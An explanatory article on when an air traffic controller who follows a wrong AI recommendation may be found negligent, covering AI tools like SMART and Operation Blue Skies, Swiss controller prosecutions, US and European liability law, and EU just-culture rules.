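# When an Air Traffic Controller Follows a Wrong AI Recommendation: Negligence, Understanding of the AI, and Training

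## Controllers, AI recommendations and negligence

An air traffic controller keeps aircraft safely apart by giving pilots instructions and clearances. Computers have warned controllers of danger for decades. Some newer tools that use artificial intelligence (AI) also recommend an action, such as a new route or a change of altitude, which the controller may accept, change or reject. If a controller follows a wrong recommendation and two aircraft collide, a court may have to decide whether the controller was negligent. Negligence means roughly that the controller took less care than a reasonable controller would have, and that harm followed. The court's decision depends a good deal on what the controller understood about the tool, and therefore on training.

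### What a controller does

Controllers divide the work by phase of flight. Tower controllers handle runways and taxiways, approach controllers handle traffic climbing and descending around airports, and en route controllers handle the cruise. Each works in a defined block of airspace, which ranges from a few cubic miles at the busiest airports to more than 30,000 cubic miles at high altitude, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* Controllers follow each aircraft's position, altitude and speed on displays that draw on radar and the aircraft's own position reports, and tower controllers also look out of the window. They must constantly plan ahead, and a heavy workload raises the risk that they fail to anticipate something.

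Separation is the minimum distance that the rules require between aircraft. Where controllers have radar, the usual minimum is 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) vertically. Near airports, a horizontal minimum of 3 nautical miles is common. An aircraft may pass directly over another if they are 1,000 feet apart vertically. A loss of separation occurs only when both the horizontal and vertical distances are below the minimum. Above 41,000 feet, the vertical minimum rises to 2,000 feet. Over the oceans, beyond the reach of radar, the horizontal minimums are generally larger.

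These distances leave little time. Two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots each would close a gap of 5 nautical miles in 20 seconds.

### How a recommendation becomes an instruction

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are on crossing tracks. The software uses their positions, their flight plans and the wind to project both tracks some minutes ahead, and calculates that they will pass 3 nautical miles apart. It tries out possible changes and displays one, a ten-degree right turn for the second aircraft, on the controller's screen. The controller compares this with the rest of the traffic and accepts it, changes it or overrides it (rejects it and does something else). Neither aircraft does anything different until the controller gives an instruction by radio or data-link text message. The pilot reads it back, the controller checks the readback, and the pilot turns.

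A recommendation is wrong if following it would lead to a loss of separation or some other danger, even if the software worked as its developers intended. For example, the software may have used out-of-date wind data.

### Rule-based and machine-learned tools

The most familiar of the older tools is the conflict alert. It projects each aircraft's current path ahead, typically by up to about two minutes, and flashes a warning if two aircraft would come closer than a set distance. Engineers wrote that rule, and a controller can learn it. The controller must still decide how to resolve the conflict. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. According to Scientific American, tower controllers saw warnings at least 20 seconds before the collision and tried to notify both aircraft.

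A tool that follows fixed rules is predictable, but not always right. TCAS, the collision avoidance system on board aircraft, gives pilots instructions to climb or descend, called resolution advisories. James Kuchar of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory told Scientific American that TCAS is very successful but rigid, and tends to give false alarms when aircraft fly close together, which they do more often now than in the 1980s, when TCAS was developed.

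A machine-learned tool instead gets its behaviour from examples, without anyone writing a rule for each situation. Its developers choose a type of model and a large set of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples well. Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* reported that Project Bluebird, a British research project, trains its AI on recorded traffic that includes 10 million flight paths. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA (2026)) states that the behaviour of such a model cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it, and that AI systems may be sensitive to changes in operating context, to data quality and to updates of the model.

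*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, points out that an ordinary program does exactly what its programmers specified as long as its inputs are stable, and that at least a software analyst can explain it. The paper argues that pilots cannot follow how a learned model reached its answer, however much theoretical training they have, unless the designers add a layer of explanation. The same must hold for controllers. A controller can still learn where a tool tends to fail from test results or colleagues' experience, but cannot work it out from a rule in the manual. A tool trained mostly on ordinary days may do badly during a rare airspace closure, and the screen may look the same as usual.

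### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI in aviation into four levels, according to how the system and its human user share the work.

| Level | What the AI does | An example from air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, without direct contact with the user and without a link to decisions | Software that sorts recorded traffic data |
| 1 | Supports a person in gathering information, analysing it or deciding | A tool that proposes a turn to the controller |
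| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically, in cooperation with a person who oversees it | A tower assistant that carries out routine tasks unless the controller vetoes them |
| 3 | Performs operations with limited or no human intervention in real time | A system that separates traffic by itself |

A recommendation falls under Level 1. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes EASA's finer categories, in which 1A is machine-learning support of a kind that already exists and 1B is a "cognitive assistant". A tool that proposes instructions fits 1B best, but in practice it can easily become a Level 2 system. If the software sends the clearance to the aircraft when the controller clicks "accept", it is acting as well as recommending, which is close to category 2A, an agent that completes tasks on the operator's demand.

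The levels describe how people and AI divide the work. They do not settle who is to blame, but they do affect how much proof a tool needs before anyone relies on it. For AI tools that approved aviation organisations use, EASA suggests that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the tool without that check, EASA suggests qualifying it in proportion to the risk. A controller using a Level 1 tool can hardly provide such a check with twenty seconds to decide and a dozen other aircraft on the screen, and EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

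### Tools in use and on trial in late 2026

**United States.** The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates American aviation and runs air traffic control, put SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) into use around Washington on 21 September 2026. On 10 November it announced the extension of SMART to all 22 en route centres in the country (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to identify congestion before it develops. It is a planning tool and does not recommend how a controller should resolve a conflict in the next two minutes. According to *Flying*, it was to start with traffic at 24,000 feet and above.

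FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and forward SMART's recommendations to a command centre in Virginia, and from there they go to individual facilities. According to Ryan, local management decides whether to use them, and controllers remain responsible for separation. But according to an Ars Technica report reproduced in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), local controllers decide. The difference matters for negligence, because a controller who carries out a manager's decision has exercised less judgement than one who accepts a proposal on the merits. In a letter of 9 October, which the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published, members of Congress had already asked whether controllers can override a SMART recommendation after the facility's leadership has accepted it. They also asked which AI models SMART uses, so the label "AI"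 does not by itself establish how much of the output comes from machine learning.

The same letter refers to a 90-day evaluation before nationwide deployment, but the nationwide extension came on day 50. Twenty-four House Democrats complained on 24 November that they had still received no substantive proof of proper validation (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). The FAA's published results up to 10 November are 180 rerouted flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. These figures measure efficiency and don't show how often the recommendations are wrong, which would interest a court more.

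A British trial, Operation Blue Skies, comes closer to the case of a controller who turns a machine's output into an instruction for a particular aircraft. It tests whether small changes of altitude can prevent contrails, the ice clouds that form behind aircraft and can warm the climate. The University of Cambridge's *Operation Blue Skies takes off* (2026) describes a £5 million programme with trials over two winters in Shanwick, the eastern half of the North Atlantic corridor. Google's AI models forecast where contrails will form and persist, and controllers can move a flight by up to 2,000 feet to avoid those areas, on 20 to 40 days each winter, according to Aero Corner's *The UK Just Launched the World's First Airspace-Scale Contrail Avoidance Trial*. NATS, the main body that employs controllers and runs air traffic control in Britain, assesses the trial's safety and trains the controllers,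 according to the Aerospace Technology Institute's *Operation Blue Skies Takes Off*. International Airport Review notes that AirNav Ireland handles the voice communications, so the controller does not speak to the pilot.

Controllers in Shanwick have no radar coverage, and a change of 2,000 feet can take an aircraft through a level that another aircraft occupies. The change can be unsafe even if the contrail forecast is accurate, because the forecast only predicts where the air is cold and humid, and the controller is still responsible for checking for other traffic.

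Two other British systems are further from giving controllers instructions to pass on to pilots. As Scientific American described it in 2025, Aimee, which NATS has tested at Heathrow, uses cameras to monitor aircraft on and near the runways and flags possible conflicts. The controller decides what to do, so Aimee's output is closer to an alert than a recommendation. Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is still research. Its AI agents direct traffic themselves in a computer model of British airspace. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) explains that the model can run at up to 200 times real speed and that qualified controllers assess the agents' competence in it. In one set of trials, Aerospace America reported, an agent controlled historic traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers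 directed historic traffic in the layer above. The agents failed an initial test, which the project team attributed to processing power in an article for CANSO, the service providers' association. In a shadow trial planned for 2026, the agents would work on live data and researchers would compare their decisions with those of the controllers in charge.

**Continental Europe.** The examples in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* were prototypes in 2025. One was a digital assistant for remote towers that could take certain actions unless the controller vetoed them. Licensed pilots and controllers tried such prototypes in simulations. The regulation is also unfinished. EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and published a further draft of its guidance in June 2026.

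In its *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group* (2026), the international federation of controllers' associations (IFATCA) suspects that researchers expect too much of AI in the core task of separation. It sees more potential in prediction and in processing voice and images. Controllers have a stake in that conclusion, but it matches what has reached operations so far. SMART predicts congestion and the Shanwick models predict contrails, and in both cases controllers still handle separation.

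### Negligence and mental models

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a claimant alleging negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by falling below the standard of care, that the breach caused harm of a foreseeable kind, and that there was actual damage, such as an injury or a financial loss. The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonable person in the defendant's role. Civil-law countries such as France similarly require fault, damage and a causal link between them.

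Suppose a driver follows a satnav's instruction to turn left, enters a one-way street against the traffic, and hits a cyclist, whose arm is broken. Drivers owe a duty of care to other road users, and this driver breached it because a careful driver would have seen the no-entry sign. Without the turn there would have been no collision, and the broken arm is the damage. If a storm had blown the sign down the night before, the injury and its cause would be the same, but it would be much harder to show that the driver was careless.

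For controllers the duty is seldom in dispute, since the safety of the people on board is the purpose of the job. Breach is usually the difficult element: would a reasonable controller have accepted this recommendation, at that moment, with that information? Causation can be difficult too, for example if the aircraft were already so close that no instruction would have kept them apart. Damage rules out many claims at the start. Most losses of separation injure nobody, and without damage there is normally nothing to sue for, although an employer or a prosecutor may still take the matter up. (Employers in aviation are supposed to follow "just culture", the principle that staff do not face punishment for acts in keeping with their experience and training, but do for gross negligence and wilful violations.)

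The controller's beliefs about the tool matter mainly when deciding whether the controller breached the duty of care. These beliefs form a mental model, which is a person's working idea of what a system does, what it uses, and when it fails. For example, many people wrongly think a room thermostat works like a tap, so it makes sense to them to turn it up to 30 degrees to warm the room faster. An ordinary thermostat only switches the heating on until the room reaches the set temperature, so the room warms at the same rate and then gets too hot.

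If an AI tool that uses only radar tracks and flight plans proposes a turn towards a thunderstorm, a controller who knows the tool's limits is likely to override it, while one who assumes it takes storms into account is likely to accept the turn. Whether the second controller was negligent depends on whether a reasonable controller would have shared the mistaken belief, which in turn depends on what the service provider taught and what the manual contained. Even a controller who understands the tool may still follow a wrong recommendation because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

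By early December 2026, probably no court had judged a controller for following a machine-learned recommendation, though a lower court may have ruled on an earlier tool. SMART had been in operation for eleven weeks, the Shanwick trial was due to have its first winter, and litigation over aviation accidents usually takes years. IFATCA's report of April 2026 cites no ruling, and it mentions that members of the working group were still finishing articles on legal liability. It argues that controllers cannot reasonably bear full responsibility for errors of opaque automation whose design they cannot influence, but this is a professional body's position, not a statement of the law. For now, lawyers have to work from general negligence law and older cases about controllers and conventional equipment.

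## Which proceedings a controller can face, and who pays

Accepting a wrong recommendation can count as negligence in one proceeding and not in another, so the first step is to identify the proceeding. Suppose a controller in Switzerland accepts a recommended turn without noticing a conflict, and two airliners pass 1 nautical mile apart at the same altitude. Nobody is hurt. Safety investigators will try to establish how it happened, without assigning blame. The service provider (the public body or company that employs the controller) may take the controller off the position for a while. A prosecutor may bring charges, because Swiss law punishes negligent endangerment even if nobody is injured. The unhurt passengers probably have no civil claim. If the aircraft had collided, the claims would be far larger than a controller could pay, and the state or the service provider would normally pay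 them.

### The safety investigation

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) conducts these investigations. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the NTSB's chairwoman, Homendy (2026), described the task as establishing the facts, the circumstances and the cause or probable cause. A finding that a controller's instruction caused a collision is not a finding of negligence, because even a careful controller can give a fatal instruction, for example if the display shows a wrong altitude.

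Investigators are likely to be the first outsiders to see what an AI tool recommended, which data it used, and how many seconds the controller took to accept the recommendation. Lawyers will want the same information later. In the United States, Congress has barred them from using the NTSB's own reports in civil suits for damages, but courts admit its investigators' factual reports. In England, the Court of Appeal decided in 2014 that a claimant could rely on an official accident report.

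Swiss safety investigators publish their reports, and prosecutors can use them against controllers. According to *Just Culture in Switzerland* (Hummel and Baumgartner, 2023), a prosecutor used the investigators' report on a 2011 incident at Zurich airport to bring charges against the controller. *Conviction of air traffic controller* (2019), a commentary by the law firm VISCHER on another Swiss case, criticises the trial court for assessing the risk of collision solely from the safety investigators' analysis, without appointing an expert under the rules of criminal procedure. It also warns that people who help the investigators may incriminate themselves. For example, a controller who tells an investigator "I usually just accept the AI's turns" is giving useful safety information but may also be giving the prosecution evidence.

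### Employer and licence action

An employer that doubts a controller's competence can take them off duty the same day, without proving negligence. In the EU, controllers also need a licence from a national authority, which can suspend or revoke it if the holder no longer meets the requirements.

These measures can harm a controller more than a court case does. Fabian Hummel, who co-wrote *Just Culture in Switzerland*, was the controller in the Zurich incident of 2011. Two weeks later, he learned that he could not work in the tower for the time being, though he could continue on approach. After another incident, on approach, management and the union agreed to move him to non-operational work. The courts eventually acquitted him, but he did not work as a fully qualified tower controller again until the end of 2021. The service provider has since introduced a procedure under which a controller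 leaves the position after a serious incident only until the first results of the internal investigation are known.

Employers also differ in what they discipline. In *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023), an issue of Eurocontrol's safety magazine *HindSight*, the Romanian service provider ROMATSA describes a principle under which individuals are accountable if they knowingly violate safety procedures or policies. A controller who honestly believed a wrong recommendation would face little risk of discipline under that principle, unless the procedures required a check and the controller knowingly skipped it.

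### Criminal prosecution: ordinary or gross negligence

Criminal law differs most from country to country. Some countries allow a conviction for ordinary negligence, while others require gross negligence, meaning care that falls far below the expected standard.

Switzerland belongs to the stricter group. Article 237 of its criminal code covers anyone who puts people's life and limb in danger by endangering public traffic on the roads, on water or in the air. The penalty for doing so negligently is up to three years in prison or a monetary penalty. The prosecutor has to prove a concrete danger, but not an injury. Japan has also convicted controllers over a near miss.

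In England, a conviction for gross negligence manslaughter requires a death, a serious and obvious risk of death at the time, and a breach so bad that the jury considers it criminal. Most American states similarly require recklessness or a gross departure from reasonable care to punish an accidental killing. But the Air Navigation Order 2016, which applies in England, creates a lesser offence of "recklessly or negligently" acting in a manner likely to endanger an aircraft, and that wording does not require gross negligence.

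French law uses both thresholds. Ordinary negligence is enough if the defendant caused the harm directly. Someone who caused it only indirectly must have deliberately broken a specific safety rule, or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a grave risk they could not have been unaware of. Lawyers could argue about whether a controller causes harm directly or indirectly by passing on an AI recommendation that a pilot then follows.

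A controller who accepts a wrong turn after a quick look at the screen, and misses a conflict visible there, may well have committed ordinary negligence. It would rarely be gross negligence without something worse, such as ignoring an alarm the controller had heard. The proceedings the controller faces may therefore depend more on the country where the aircraft came too close than on anything the controller did.

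### The Swiss prosecutions

Prosecutions of controllers are rare, as Hummel and Baumgartner acknowledge, but Switzerland has had several in a short period. None of them involved an AI recommendation.

| Occurrence | Charge | Outcome | Time to the latest known judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich airport, March 2011: two airliners begin take-off on crossing runways | Negligent disruption of public transport | Acquittal in 2016, conviction on appeal in 2018, acquittal after a Federal Supreme Court ruling in October 2019 | More than 8 years |
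| Zurich airport, August 2012: near collision of an airliner and a light aircraft | Negligent disruption of public transport | Acquittal by the Zurich superior court, announced in February 2021 | About 8½ years |
| Napf region, April 2013: two airliners lose separation | Negligent disruption of public transport | Conviction, final in June 2019, with a suspended monetary penalty | More than 6 years |
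| Near the Susten Pass, August 2016: a fighter jet hits a mountain and the pilot dies | Negligent homicide | Conviction, confirmed on appeal, with a suspended fine; not yet final when announced | More than 8½ years |

The Napf case began with a mix-up between two Ryanair aircraft. According to VISCHER, the pilot of one asked to climb because of expected turbulence but did not give a call sign. The controller did not ask who was calling and cleared the other Ryanair aircraft to climb. The pilot who had asked then climbed without a clearance and came close to an Airbus of the Portuguese airline TAP. Warning systems worked and both crews took evasive action. At their closest, the aircraft were 1.5 kilometres apart horizontally and 198 metres vertically. The required minimum was 9.26 kilometres horizontally or 305 metres vertically. Nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged.

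The federal prosecutor first imposed a fine of 20,000 Swiss francs by written order, which the controller contested. In May 2018 the Federal Criminal Court convicted the controller and imposed a penalty of 60 daily units of 300 francs (18,000 francs in all), suspended for two years. The Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction on 27 June 2019. This was the first conviction of a controller to take legal effect in Switzerland, according to AIN's *ATC Reps Warn of Safety Fallout from Swiss Court Ruling* (2019). The Ryanair pilot had already received a penalty order for the same offence.

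Two parts of the Supreme Court's reasoning would matter in a case about an AI tool. The judges held that controllers must anticipate mistakes by others because they have a specific control function, and rejected the defence that aircraft carry warning systems which can correct a human error. A prosecutor could argue by analogy that a controller who must anticipate a pilot's omitted call sign must also anticipate a wrong AI recommendation, and is not excused because another system would probably have caught the error. The defence could reply that the controller had no reason to distrust equipment that the service provider had approved and told staff to use. No Swiss court seems to have decided between these arguments.

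Many people criticized the ruling. VISCHER objects that the court came close to punishing an abstract danger, although the offence requires a concrete one. VISCHER also argues that minor negligence that causes no harm does not belong in criminal law. In its statement *The Swiss Justice System is setting new unheard-of standards*, the controllers' federation IFATCA says the court convicted an individual for a shortcoming of the system.

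Four months later, the same Supreme Court ruled in Hummel's favour, mainly because of how it assessed the danger. That does not mean it found he had been careful. Under this offence, a controller's guilt can depend on how close the aircraft came, which is partly luck.

In the fighter jet case, the controller gave the pilot an altitude of 10,000 feet instead of the minimum of 15,000. A military court first imposed a suspended penalty of 60 daily rates of 170 francs, according to Swissinfo's *Air traffic controller blamed for fatal military crash*. The appeals court also found the controller guilty and set the suspended fine at 11,400 francs, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss military jet crash*. The presiding judge said the radio message was an instruction that the pilot could trust. The court acknowledged a chain of unfortunate circumstances, including stress, the controller's level of training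 and a radar more than 60 years old, but it did not acquit the controller. Inadequate training and poor equipment are among the first things that a controller with an AI tool would point to, and this case suggests that they may not prevent a criminal conviction.

Prosecutors can also charge managers. In 2002 a passenger jet and a cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany while Skyguide, the Swiss service provider, was controlling them. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees, three of them managers, of negligent manslaughter (DW, *Air Traffic Execs Guilty*, 2007). The judge found that the managers had taken too little care by leaving one controller in charge. Managers who put an unsuitable AI tool into service could face a similar accusation.

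### Civil claims in the United States

No controller could compensate the families of 67 people. In the United States, people who claim that an FAA controller was negligent sue the federal government under the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA). The act makes the government liable for its employees' negligence roughly as a private employer would be, and state law sets the standard of care.

The claimant first has to file a claim with the agency, and can go to court once the agency has rejected it or gone six months without deciding. A judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. The controller is personally immune if the conduct fell within the scope of the job. If the controller is sued, the Attorney General can certify that the conduct was within that scope, and the government then replaces the controller as defendant. The controller remains immune even if an exception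 in the act protects the government from liability. The immunity does not cover criminal charges or controllers at the more than 250 American towers run by private contractors. A claimant in a case involving one of those towers would normally sue the contractor.

The most important exception concerns "discretionary functions". Under the Supreme Court's two-part test, it applies only if the employee had a choice, rather than a rule prescribing what to do, and the choice was of a kind that involves public policy, such as weighing safety against cost. The Court has given the example of an official who drives carelessly on government business. Driving takes constant judgement, but not about policy, so the government is still liable.

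Mahoney (2025), in *Aviation Collisions*, puts the rule more narrowly. He writes that a claim about air traffic control must arise from the violation of a specific mandatory statute, regulation or policy. This leaves out the careless driver, but it does describe how lawyers proceed in practice: successful suits, he notes, usually rest on a violation of the FAA's manual for controllers, Order JO 7110.65. For example, the manual obliges controllers to keep aircraft that fly under instrument flight rules a minimum distance apart, and a controller has no discretion about that. On the other side of the line, Mahoney cites a case in which the FAA was immune for contracting out a tower for budgetary reasons, although the private controller was inexperienced. (Mahoney's firm represents families in the Washington litigation.)

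Under this test, the FAA's decision to buy an AI tool, or to extend it nationwide before a longer trial period, would probably count as policy, but a controller's decision to accept a particular turn recommended by the tool would not. A family may therefore have to build its case on what the controller did in twenty seconds, even if it believes that deploying the tool was the real mistake. The trial would focus mainly on the controller, although the controller would not pay any damages. The family might also sue the tool's manufacturer under product liability rules, which differ from the rules for suing the FAA.

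### Civil claims in Europe

European countries reach a similar result in different ways. In England, an employer is vicariously liable for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. NATS, as a company, would therefore be liable for its controllers' negligence. A claimant could in principle sue the controller as well, but would gain little from it.

In France, most controllers are civil servants, and the state normally pays for mistakes they make in the course of their duties. In Germany, the constitution makes the state liable when someone exercising a public function breaches an official duty owed to a third party. The state can recover the money from that person only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The distinction between ordinary and gross negligence therefore also matters in civil law, where it can determine whether a controller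 has to pay anything.

A state can be held liable for a collision in its airspace even if a foreign provider was controlling the aircraft. The Swiss provider Skyguide was controlling the two aircraft that collided over Überlingen, but in 2006 a court in Konstanz held Germany liable to the Russian airline because control of German airspace was a task of the German state. If a provider in one country uses an AI tool in another country's airspace, the claimant's lawyers need to know which state was responsible for air traffic control there before they ask who chose the tool.

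### What the US government has conceded about the Washington controller

Even when a government accepts liability, it may have to concede little about its controller, as the litigation over the January 2025 collision near Washington shows. An Army helicopter collided with a passenger jet that the airline PSA was operating for American Airlines. According to the NTSB (2026), the helicopter's crew told the controller that they had the traffic in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually, and the controller approved. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it.

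The families sued American Airlines, PSA and the United States. In its answer to their complaint in December 2025, the United States (2025) admitted that it had owed the victims a duty of care, had breached it, and had thereby caused the accident. But the admission concerns the Army pilots, who failed to see and avoid the jet. On the controller, the government's position has several parts:

- **Scope of employment.** The government admits that the FAA staff whom the plaintiffs accuse were acting within the scope of their employment. This protects them from having to pay personally.
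- **Standard of care.** It admits that controllers have to exercise reasonable care under certain circumstances, and that the FAA's manual is evidence of the standard.
- **Breach of a rule.** It admits that the controller did not comply with one paragraph of the manual. As Good Morning America reported, this paragraph applies to aircraft on converging courses, and requires the controller to tell the other aircraft about the traffic and about the use of visual separation.
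- **Causation.** It denies that any negligence by the controllers on duty in the tower caused the accident.

The government admits that the controller did not comply with the manual and that the manual is evidence of the standard of care, but it does not admit negligence. Some press reports have said the government admitted that the controller "negligently violated" the manual, but that phrase comes from the plaintiffs' complaint. The government also denies the plaintiffs' allegations that the controller should have issued safety alerts, that training and supervision were inadequate, and that it was negligent to combine the helicopter position with another. It invokes the discretionary function exception for certain claims.

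The denial of causation will be contested. An Army report made public in October 2026 describes how the controller could have prevented the crash, according to ABC News' *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision and calls for safety fixes* (2026). The report concludes that the controller should have told the helicopter's crew more about where the jet was and should have warned the jet. It also blames failures in the Army and calls two broken radio transmissions the most salient contributing factor. If a warning to the jet would have prevented the collision, it is hard to deny that its absence was a cause in fact. The government could still argue that the missing warning was too remote to be a legal cause.

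The airlines told the judge that they had complied with federal safety standards and that the families should primarily pursue the government (Chiem, 2026, *American Airlines, PSA Eye Exit In DCA Midair Collision Suits*). The judge has set the trial for April 2027 (AVweb, *Judge Sets 2027 Trial in Fatal D.C. Midair Collision Case*).

The case involves no AI recommendation, but the government could use the same defence in a case that does. Suppose the manual required controllers to check every recommended turn against the surrounding traffic, and the recordings showed that a controller accepted a turn within a second. The government could admit that the controller broke the rule, but argue that a proper check would not have revealed the error in time.

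### Just culture in European law

Regulation (EU) 376/2014, which governs the reporting of occurrences (safety-related events, from minor incidents to accidents), defines the principle of just culture. The principle protects front-line staff from punishment for conduct "commensurate with their experience and training", except for gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. Its purpose is to encourage reporting. A controller who expects to be punished for accepting a wrong recommendation may not report it, and the service provider may then never learn that the tool made it.

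Under Article 16, which applies this principle, an employer may not penalise staff on the basis of an occurrence report. In disciplinary and administrative proceedings, nobody may use the information in a report against the person who made it or anyone it mentions. Member states also may not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches of the law that they learn of only through a report.

Article 16(10) removes these protections in two situations. The first is wilful misconduct. The second is a manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk, together with a profound failure to take the care that the circumstances evidently require, which causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises aviation safety. Most controllers who accept a wrong recommendation would fall far short of this threshold. The requirement that the risk be obvious particularly helps them, because a machine-learned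 tool can fail without anything unusual appearing on the screen. A controller who has seen the same tool make the same error twice that week has a weaker argument that the risk was not obvious.

These rules protect controllers from prosecution less than they might hope. The duty to refrain from proceedings does not override national criminal law. It also covers only what the authorities learn through a report, and a loss of separation leaves other evidence, such as radar data, radio recordings and pilots' testimony. National parliaments decide what counts as a crime, so if the criminal code punishes ordinary negligence, a prosecutor does not have to show gross negligence just because an aviation regulation uses that term.

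The regulation does require member states to arrange in advance how their aviation and judicial authorities will cooperate. The Netherlands has a specialised aviation prosecutor, who explained the Dutch system to Swiss prosecutors at a training session that IFATCA organised. After the Napf conviction, organisations of service providers, controllers and pilots asked the Swiss government to bring national law into line with just culture. In a 2022 report, the government said a solution for individual sectors was possible. In 2023, Hummel and Baumgartner still considered the outcome uncertain.

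### Controllers without training in AI

In *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence*, Baumgartner and Malakis (2023), both air traffic controllers, base an argument on the words "experience and training". They point out that the definition measures a controller's conduct against the controller's own training, and that controllers receive no formal training on machine learning and its limitations. If a controller without this training follows a bad suggestion from an AI assistant, one can argue that the decision was fully commensurate with the controller's experience and training. It would be hard to blame the controller, and responsibility would shift to the organisation that should have provided the training.

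This is a persuasive reading of the definition, but it does not cover every error. Controllers have years of training in checking for conflicting traffic before they issue an instruction. If a recommended turn leads straight towards an aircraft that is plainly visible on the screen, the controller can reject it without knowing anything about machine learning. The argument works best for errors that only someone who understood the tool would have suspected, such as a route through airspace that had closed that morning when the closure was missing from the software's data.

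The argument is also about punishment. A family suing for damages does not have to show that anyone deserves punishment. If the service provider failed to train the controller, the family gains a second ground for its claim. In a criminal court, poor training may reduce the penalty without preventing a conviction, as in the fighter jet case.

It is also unclear how much training would change the result. Baumgartner and Malakis ask whether controllers should understand terms such as overfitting, feature engineering and hyper-parameter selection before they work with digital assistants. They suspect that most would need a lot of teaching. But a controller who can define overfitting may still not know that a particular tool ignores thunderstorms, which is what they need to know when deciding whether to override its recommendation. A service provider could give a general course on AI and claim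 that its controllers were trained, without having told them anything that would have helped.

### Should the law redefine "honest mistake"?

Baumgartner and Malakis go further and propose that aviation consider redefining just culture, including the line between negligence and an honest mistake. They argue that just culture depends on people being able to tell acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. If nobody can explain why a neural network made a "peculiar suggestion", people will find it difficult to judge whether a controller should have recognised that it was wrong. Baumgartner and Malakis admit that they have no definitive answers, and they do not offer a new definition.

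There is a case for clearer guidance, because a disciplinary panel may not know whether to treat a controller's trust in an AI tool as a mistake. A controller who accepts a recommendation against their own instinct because the tool has been right many times before has made a reasoned decision to trust equipment, which is different from a slip of the tongue or a misread label.

A new legal definition of just culture would probably not help much. The present one already takes experience and training into account, so it adapts when the tools change. It doesn't include the phrase "honest mistake", which comes from how people in aviation talk about just culture, and they can refine that in manuals and company policies without amending a regulation. A separate rule for AI would also require someone to decide which tools count as AI, which is difficult when a service provider does not disclose what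 a product contains. Two controllers who made the same error could then face different rules because only one of their tools used machine learning.

A special definition of just culture could leave controllers worse off. If legislators listed what a careful user of AI must do before accepting a recommendation, a prosecutor could treat each omission as proof of carelessness, even when traffic left no time to complete the list. The new definition would also not change the criminal provisions behind the Swiss convictions, which punish ordinary negligence. Controllers who fear prosecution would gain more from an amendment to the criminal code, such as a requirement of gross negligence where nobody was hurt.

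## What a reasonable controller does with a recommendation

In any proceeding, a finding of negligence requires a standard of care to measure the controller's conduct against. No statute sets how long a controller must look at a recommended turn before passing it on, so a court has to work that out from written procedures, common practice and expert evidence. The standard is objective, so a controller who tried hard can still fall short of it. English courts hold a newly qualified professional to the standard of the post they fill.

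### How a court builds the standard

Most cases start with the controllers' manual. The FAA's *Chapter 1. General* (2025), which opens Order JO 7110.65, requires controllers to know the provisions that apply to their work and to use their best judgement in situations the order does not cover. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) publishes the *Manual of Air Traffic Services (MATS) Part 1* (2025) "for the guidance of civil air traffic controllers". A court will normally look at the edition in force when the error occurred. The FAA plans to publish a new edition on 24 December 2026, so the same error could fall under different wording before and after that date.

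Following or breaking the manual does not by itself settle whether a controller was negligent. The legal services of Eurocontrol and DFS, Germany's service provider, observe in *TCAS RA Display to Controllers* that courts increasingly hold controllers liable for performing their duties negligently, whether or not those duties are in the manual. They also cite the CAA's legal experts, who think that nobody can define the limits of a controller's duty of care in advance. A controller who completed every written step for accepting a recommendation could therefore still be negligent if another aircraft was plainly in the way.

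Common practice helps the defence, because it is harder to call one controller careless for accepting the tool's turns after a glance if nearly everyone in the unit does the same. In England, since a 1957 case, professionals are generally not negligent if a responsible body of their colleagues would have acted the same way, but a court can reject a practice that does not stand up to logical analysis. American courts also treat custom as evidence that does not settle the question. In 1932 an appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a gale because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied them. A court could likewise find that a whole unit of controllers trusted its tool too readily. In the first weeks after a tool enters service, the defence has no common practice to cite.

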